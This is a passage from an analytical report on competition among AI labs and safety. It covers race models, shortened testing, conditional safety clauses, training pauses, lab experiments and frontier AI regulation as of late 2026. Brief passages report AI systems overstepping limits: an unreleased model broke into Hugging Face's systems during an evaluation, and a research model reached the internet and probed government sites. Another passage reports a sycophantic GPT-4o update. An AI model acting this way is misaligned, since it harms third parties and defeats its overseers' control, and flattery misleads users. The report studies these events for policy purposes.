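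If each of two competing labs sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. If the news arrives slowly, a lab that stops first falls behind while its rival continues and the danger remains, so racing until disaster strikes can be a stable outcome. Faster news rules out this outcome, and if the news is fast enough, the labs overshoot the limit only briefly on average.

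Faster news can also do harm if a lab doubts that its rival would ever stop. In one of the paper's examples, disaster arrives after a year of racing on average, and each lab sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months on average, two willing labs may stop together, though they may also race forever. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, a lab can gain by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, the chance that two willing labs never stop could be as high as 30%.

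These results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams cannot react to what they learn. Knowing how close a rival is can encourage shortcuts, but being able to check that it has kept to a slower pace can make restraint possible. Ideally, a monitoring scheme would reveal breaches quickly without publishing each lab's exact position. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end.

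### Where the models disagree

The effect of adding a lab depends on what it brings with it and whose behaviour creates the danger.

| Model | What an extra lab changes | Source of the danger | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Adds a team of random capability | The winner's shortcuts | Usually rises |
| Polborn | Makes a small lead less decisive | The least careful lab | Highest with two labs, if winning is worth less than catastrophe costs |
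| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Divides the same resources further | Too much speed and too little safety | Rises |
| Gan | Adds a rival with its own computing power | The speed of every lab | Rises in the cases calculated |

If two labs merge and pool their computing power, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is the closest fit, and it predicts a safer race. If a lab closes and its rivals gain nothing from it, Gan's model fits better. The effect of a merger that leaves two evenly matched labs is uncertain, because it lowers the risk from 75% to 53% in Gan's scenario but can produce the most reckless race in Polborn's model.

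The models also differ on whether labs need a rule. Gan's scenario implies an average hazard of about 92% a year, far above the upper threshold in the pacing example. At that hazard, two labs in the pacing example would have reason to hold back on their own if they started level with safety work. Gan's labs race because they cannot respond to each other and because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, whereas the leading lab in the pacing example alone controls the danger until its rival catches up. A regulator deciding whether voluntary restraint could work should therefore find out how quickly labs can detect and respond to a rival's move, and whether the labs behind the leader are dangerous too.

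### When fewer labs would not be safer

Even a monopolist may take large risks for its own profit. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the profit a lab can earn grows at 30% per period, and the hazard starts at 20% and grows at 40%. A lab whose rival never got started would accept a 44% chance of catastrophe before stopping, while two competing labs would accept up to 78%. Few members of the public would choose even the lower risk. The common rule in Gan's model has a similar weakness, since it maximizes the labs' profits and leaves out everyone else's losses.

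A monopolist also has less reason to make its products reliable, because its customers have nowhere else to go. If a government allowed labs to merge to reduce catastrophic risk, it would probably need stricter rules on ordinary reliability to compensate.

Relying on one lab could also leave a flaw in its safety methods undetected, because no rival with different methods would expose it. These theoretical models make danger depend on speed, capability and safety effort, and none of them includes the benefit of having several independent approaches. Choi and colleagues found that similar models make a race to the bottom more likely, so labs that all copy one design could miss the same flaws and still race. A merger is most likely to help if the labs already work in much the same way, because it then removes a competitor without losing much variety.

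Concentrated political power is a separate danger from accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead could turn economic dominance into political control, even "a world government dictatorship". The probability of an accident does not include this harm, and slowing the technology does not remove it. A government that merged the labs into one for safety would have to decide who controlled it and how its leaders could be replaced.

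Mergers within one country also leave foreign rivals in place, and the result may be a race between two national champions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied such a race between states. If the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A wide gap may therefore be safer than a close race, depending on how hostile the rivals are.

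Which labs compete can matter more than how many there are. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a case for a government-sponsored lab that puts safety ahead of speed, because private rivals may respond by becoming more careful. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a cautious newcomer would either match the most reckless lab or lose to it. Removing a careful lab would not help in that model either, and could make the race more reckless if only two labs remained.

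## What developers have done about safety under competitive pressure

The race models predict that labs test for less time when they have rivals, that a lab's caution depends on what its rivals do, and that a lab slows down alone only if the danger is great or it would lose little by waiting. Developers' conduct is only a rough test of these predictions, because nobody can observe what the same lab would have done without rivals. The evidence on each decision consists of the reason the lab gave, what its employees said, when it acted and how much it gave up.

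### Shorter tests at OpenAI

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on catastrophic risks. According to the Washington Post, testers compressed the safety evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

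OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the results were alarming, it planned to release an earlier version that it had already tested. Competition may have influenced the date, because OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, but none of the people the report quotes mentioned a rival.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved in the testing attributed the shorter testing time to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have become more cautious instead of less.

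Testing may also have become shorter because updates have become smaller. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days after the Financial Times report, says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A model that differs little from its predecessor needs less testing, so comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. But automated tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released two weeks after the report, had done well in automated tests.

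Safety reports also came late. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April, each before publishing its safety report. Shorter testing and late reports fit the prediction that competition speeds up releases, though they don't show whether longer tests would have found anything serious.

### Promises that depend on rivals

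The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI.

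The argument for the clause is that one developer's safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. That is plausible for help with making a weapon, but much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also modest. If one developer sets its safeguards at 40 on a scale of 100, every other developer could drop from 90 to 41 and still keep that promise. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and each developer judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

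Other developers have written similar exceptions:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also have to press the US government for regulation.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
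- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month applied its strictest category to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A rival's release could therefore take a Meta model out of that category without any change to the model.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of its clause. In May 2026 it still based its handling of the most serious risks on the framework, according to OpenAI (2026). These clauses are therefore evidence of how developers expect competition to affect them, but they are not yet known to have reduced safeguards.

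In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a more capable model adequately safe, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

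This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of rivals, since Anthropic itself gave that reason. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition is close to what the race models would predict, because a lab with a lead gives up less by waiting.

### Staff who leave

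Safety staff have often been the first to report pressure. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Georgetown Law cites reports that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers left in the months after the company dissolved his team.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but said he considered the risk from current models low. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture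 "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

People who resign in protest know the company from inside, but they are not representative of its staff. Their departures may also reduce the pressure to race, because labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and a lab that alarms its researchers may lose them to a rival. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links resignations and public warnings to a September staff meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a voluntary pause with rival labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for an industry slowdown a few days before that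 meeting.

### Pauses at OpenAI

By then OpenAI had paused some work on its own. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in another model, Astra. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

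On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in, the early results for Astra and the speed of the company's own research.

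OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it paused training. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) noted that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. The pause suggests that falling behind does not always make a lab reckless.

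Several things made the pause easier. The break-in had a named victim and an obvious culprit, so OpenAI could expect to be held responsible if it happened again. Altman said the company would still release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the announced slowdown. By then OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by holding back a training run if it can use the chips to serve customers.

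OpenAI estimated that the ongoing monitoring required by its new safeguards takes about 20% as much computation as the model use it covers, and it aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Liu also reports that online commenters had doubts, pointing out that outsiders could not check the safety work and that a lab could use "safety" to explain away a training run that had gone badly. These doubts are reasonable, but the pause followed a real break-in and a rule that OpenAI had published sixteen months earlier.

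In a second pause, from 20 September until 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the behaviour that led to the pause. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The stated reason for this pause was again an incident, and competition does not explain the decision or its timing.

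### Restraint without an incident

Anthropic's delay is a better test because, according to Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

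The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). It estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Each day gained therefore takes two to three weeks of waiting, presumably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue. The stop on releases may cost Anthropic more than the training delay, since it directly affects sales.

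Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue when it made this choice, which fits the idea that companies in the lead can more easily wait. It was also preparing to go public, so it had an extra reason to avoid an accident. The delay slowed its progress very little, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a delay that set it back further.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, restricted a model instead of delaying it. To limit misuse, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking.

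Moonshot published the weights in November, so it had to build in any protection beforehand. The model led one independent ranking of open-weight models in early December, so restricting its help with cyberattacks does not seem to have hurt its standing. Few customers need or pay for such help, which makes removing it an easy form of restraint.

All these cases fit the prediction that a lab will slow down even if its competitors don't, when it has little to lose by doing so. None of them tests whether a lab would give up its lead, or a large part of its revenue, to avoid a danger that fell mainly on other people.

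### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can separate factors that occur together in real cases. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people to play as competing technology companies, and 340 participants completed the task. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the two players split if they were tied.

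Only a winner could lose everything in a setback. The maximum chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The table gives a player's expected points if both players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, which is the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
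|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who can choose only between these two plans does best by matching the rival, as in the release race driven by fear of missing out.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk in a separate task would choose it more often too. The data supported neither prediction. The group with a maximum of 10%, which they added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the others. (One caption in the paper states the reverse, but the test statistics and regressions agree on this direction.)

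The rival's last move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the ratio falls to about 1.3 when the player had just chosen Safe, and is no longer clearly different from 1.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was a slight decrease in those odds. The findings were also exploratory, made after the main predictions had failed.

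Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who caused them, unlike the most serious risks from AI, which fall on outsiders. The experiment's best-supported lesson is that increasing an already large private penalty may have little effect, at least among online volunteers playing for small sums.

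Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. People had chosen Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, while the models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 22% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which looks like a reaction to falling behind. But it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last if the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, and GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

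The instructions had far larger effects than the race. Moving from the most cautious description of the executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races of this kind are therefore poor evidence of how companies behave. They would matter more if companies let AI agents make such decisions, because a few words in the instructions could then change how much risk an agent took.

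### Evidence from older industries

Other industries have much longer records of competition and accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially the smaller ones. Competition that lowers profits could therefore reduce safety. But the finding is a correlation, and US accident rates kept falling after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978.

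The comparison with AI is also imperfect because investors have been willing to cover large losses. OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it still stopped some of its training in August. A lab that can no longer raise money is more like Rose's struggling airline than a lab that is losing money but can still raise more.

Vehicle inspections are a closer comparison for markets where customers want less safety. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at state-capped prices. Drivers want to pass, and the public breathes the fumes when a dirty car passes. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Users who wanted fewer limits on Grok were in a similar position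 to these drivers, as are developers that choose and pay their own safety auditors.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found the same problem among credit rating agencies, where the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated the market. As Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. The same could happen in a market with many AI evaluators if developers can choose the most lenient one.

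Evidence from English hospitals suggests that competition can either harm or improve safety. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts on price as well as quality, and nobody published their death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which buyers could see, while more of their heart attack patients died. A 2006 reform fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital with more information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more competitors, without higher spending.

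Fixed prices alone cannot explain why hospitals improved, because New York's garages also had little room to compete on price, yet they became more lenient. The customers wanted different things, since patients want to survive and drivers want their cars to pass inspection. Competition among AI developers is therefore most likely to work as it did after the later hospital reform for faults that harm the user, if buyers can compare models on them. For faults that harm other people, it is more likely to work as it did among the garages, and publishing safety scores could even help some customers find the most permissive model.

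## What current rules require, and of which firms

Laws can address harms that do not drive customers away, but two laws with the same aim may affect competition quite differently. Four questions help identify these differences.

The effects of a safety rule depend on what it requires, which firms it covers, the penalty for breaking it, and what it leaves unregulated. A duty to publish a document costs little and doesn't affect release dates, whereas compulsory approval can decide who reaches the market first. A rule that applies only to large developers spares newcomers but leaves their models unchecked. A fine smaller than the cost of complying won't deter firms by itself. Firms can also still compete on anything the rule doesn't cover, so if a law governs only what developers publish, they can compete by testing less.

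The table gives short answers as of early December 2026. Several rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a rough sign of how dangerous the model could be.

| Rule | Demands | Covers | Cost of breach | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Documentation; for the largest models also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release date |
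| California, since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | Level of safety, release date |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same |
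| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Six signatories | No legal penalty | Speed, release date |
| EU Product Liability Directive, after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injury and damage | Makers of commercial software, of any size | The full damage, without a cap | Purely financial losses |
| China, since August 2023 | Security assessment and filing before launch | Services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service | Models not offered to the Chinese public |

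### The EU's duties for developers

The EU AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and applies to any developer, inside or outside the EU, that puts one on the EU market (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). European Commission guidelines treat the use of 10²³ operations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, tell deployers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

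The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the label, and the Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold.

A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The law still applies to both, but a developer outside the code has to convince the Commission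 by other means that it complies.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, neither suspends nor defers the duties of foundation model developers, according to the law firm Steptoe. It does delay the rules for "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for uses such as hiring, to December 2027, and 12 months for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, to August 2028. Until then, the act requires much more of developers than of the deployers who adapt their models for sensitive work.

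The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, also makes two smaller changes that matter for competition. It removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, so the code remains voluntary. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Google therefore answers mainly to one regulator for the Gemini app, while a start-up that builds a rival assistant on Google's model answers to national authorities. This probably helps integrated companies, unless the AI Office proves the stricter supervisor.

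Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of foundation models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can be a larger share of revenue for small firms. The €15 million figure equals 3% of revenue for a developer with €500 million in sales but 30% for one with €50 million, though any fine must be proportionate. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the AI Act does not directly determine which developer launches first.

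### Three state laws in the United States

According to Center Forward (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same pattern. All three define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates.

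Large developers must write a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. None of the three laws sets how safe a model must be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. However, developers can limit their obligations by promising little in their frameworks. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban.

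These laws affect the promises that developers make conditional on what their rivals do. California lets a large developer weaken its safety framework, including to match a reckless competitor, but the developer must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. California also requires large developers to submit risk summaries to the state for models they use only internally.

Illinois alone requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a compliance sheet from the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer still picks and pays the auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028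 as the start date for both the audit duty and the framework duty, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

The states also set different reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer active in all three will probably organise its reporting around the shorter deadline.

The penalties are small for the companies they target. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every 20 minutes. If it earned revenue at that rate for a year, its maximum EU fine would be about $800 million. If skipping a test saved a developer $10 million, a single $1 million Illinois penalty would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Penalties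 for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may hurt more than the fine, but injured people cannot sue under the Illinois law.

### Federal promises and the threat of pre-emption

The federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

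Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies are also due to form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

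A signatory that misses these dates breaks no law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The government has some informal leverage as a large customer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Each company can still choose its own speed, so Gan expected the Accord to leave the race largely intact.

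Under a separate voluntary scheme, set out in an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before launch. The threshold for covered models is classified, according to the technology writer Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president in September to publish the framework. Secrecy may be sensible where a threshold would reveal what worries the security services, but it disadvantages newcomers, who cannot tell in advance whether the government will expect them to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

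The state laws will survive only if federal law does not override, or pre-empt, them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so an order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns that the frontier laws could be among its targets. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts two failed attempts to pre-empt state AI rules through Congress before the White House published its own policy framework in March 2026.

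Two further proposals came from the House of Representatives that summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first, which a safety group criticised as too weak. The second, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the Act's duties would vary with the developer's size. Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December, so the state laws still apply.

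The content of any federal law matters more than whether it pre-empts state law. A law like the FRONTIER Act would replace three similar sets of duties with one, changing little for developers that already comply. Pre-emption without new duties would leave the six signatories with only their voluntary promises and other American developers with even less. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all asked for outside testing and a single US-led body in place of a patchwork of rules. Amodei wants that body to be able to block a release, which no American law now allows for foundation models in general.

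The states may be setting a national standard by default. Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. That is plausible for a published framework, since a developer can use one document in every state. If developers do follow the strictest standard, the Illinois audit would become the effective national requirement from 2028.

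### Liability in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, and it has no compute or revenue threshold. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Because developers replace their models every few months, the directive should soon cover most models in use.

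Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. A business cannot claim for lost profits. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product. It is unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot. The directive excludes information as such, so a developer could argue that a wrong answer is more like an error in a book than a fault in a machine.

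Within that scope, a developer may have to pay for the full damage. In Choi and colleagues' example, this liability made a single developer too cautious. Actual deterrence will be weaker, since many victims will never discover what caused their injury or won't think it worth a lawsuit.

### China's filing before launch

China's rules for generative AI are fundamentally different because they apply before release. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching a service to the public that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, at least 90% of a model's answers to a bank of 2,000 or more questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

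These tests cover discrimination and commercial misconduct as well as political content, so "safety" here includes more than preventing catastrophes and making models reliable. The process can affect which companies reach Chinese customers first. It does not apply to models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, so Chinese developers are freer abroad than at home.

### Who falls above the thresholds

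The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold of 10²⁶. A developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach the EU threshold in about three days and the US threshold in about 29. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost roughly $14 million and $140 million, respectively. The EU's extra duties therefore reach well beyond the handful of developers with the largest budgets.

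Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. By this estimate, two older open-weight models fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, although it competed with much more expensive models when it appeared. A compute threshold can therefore miss a capable model that was cheap to train.

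Outsiders can't draw up an exact list because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026, compared with about 12 a few weeks earlier. Such an abrupt jump probably reflects a change in counting more than a burst of new models. Unless the Commission raises the EU threshold, it covers more developers each year as chips improve.

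Revenue is easier to check. OpenAI and Anthropic each earn more than the $500 million threshold in a few weeks, and Google, Meta and SpaceX are also far above it. Revenue measures a firm's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a poor measure of the harm its model could do. A well-funded laboratory that trains a huge model before it has anything to sell would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would escape the framework and audit duties even if its model were as dangerous as the market leader's.

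The state laws have no general exemption for open-weight models. The EU act exempts developers of these models from most documentation duties if the licence is free and open, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The act also covers foreign developers, but a fine is little threat to a company with no offices or customers in Europe. The state laws have the same weakness against foreign developers, and a Chinese laboratory with revenue below $500 million would face only their lighter duties. Because Chinese open-weight models are widely used, this gap could affect competition as well as safety.

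### Accuracy and catastrophe

Most of the American rules above do not address ordinary reliability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. If a model gave 200 people dangerous advice about their medication in 200 separate conversations, the law would probably not apply, though the EU directive might.

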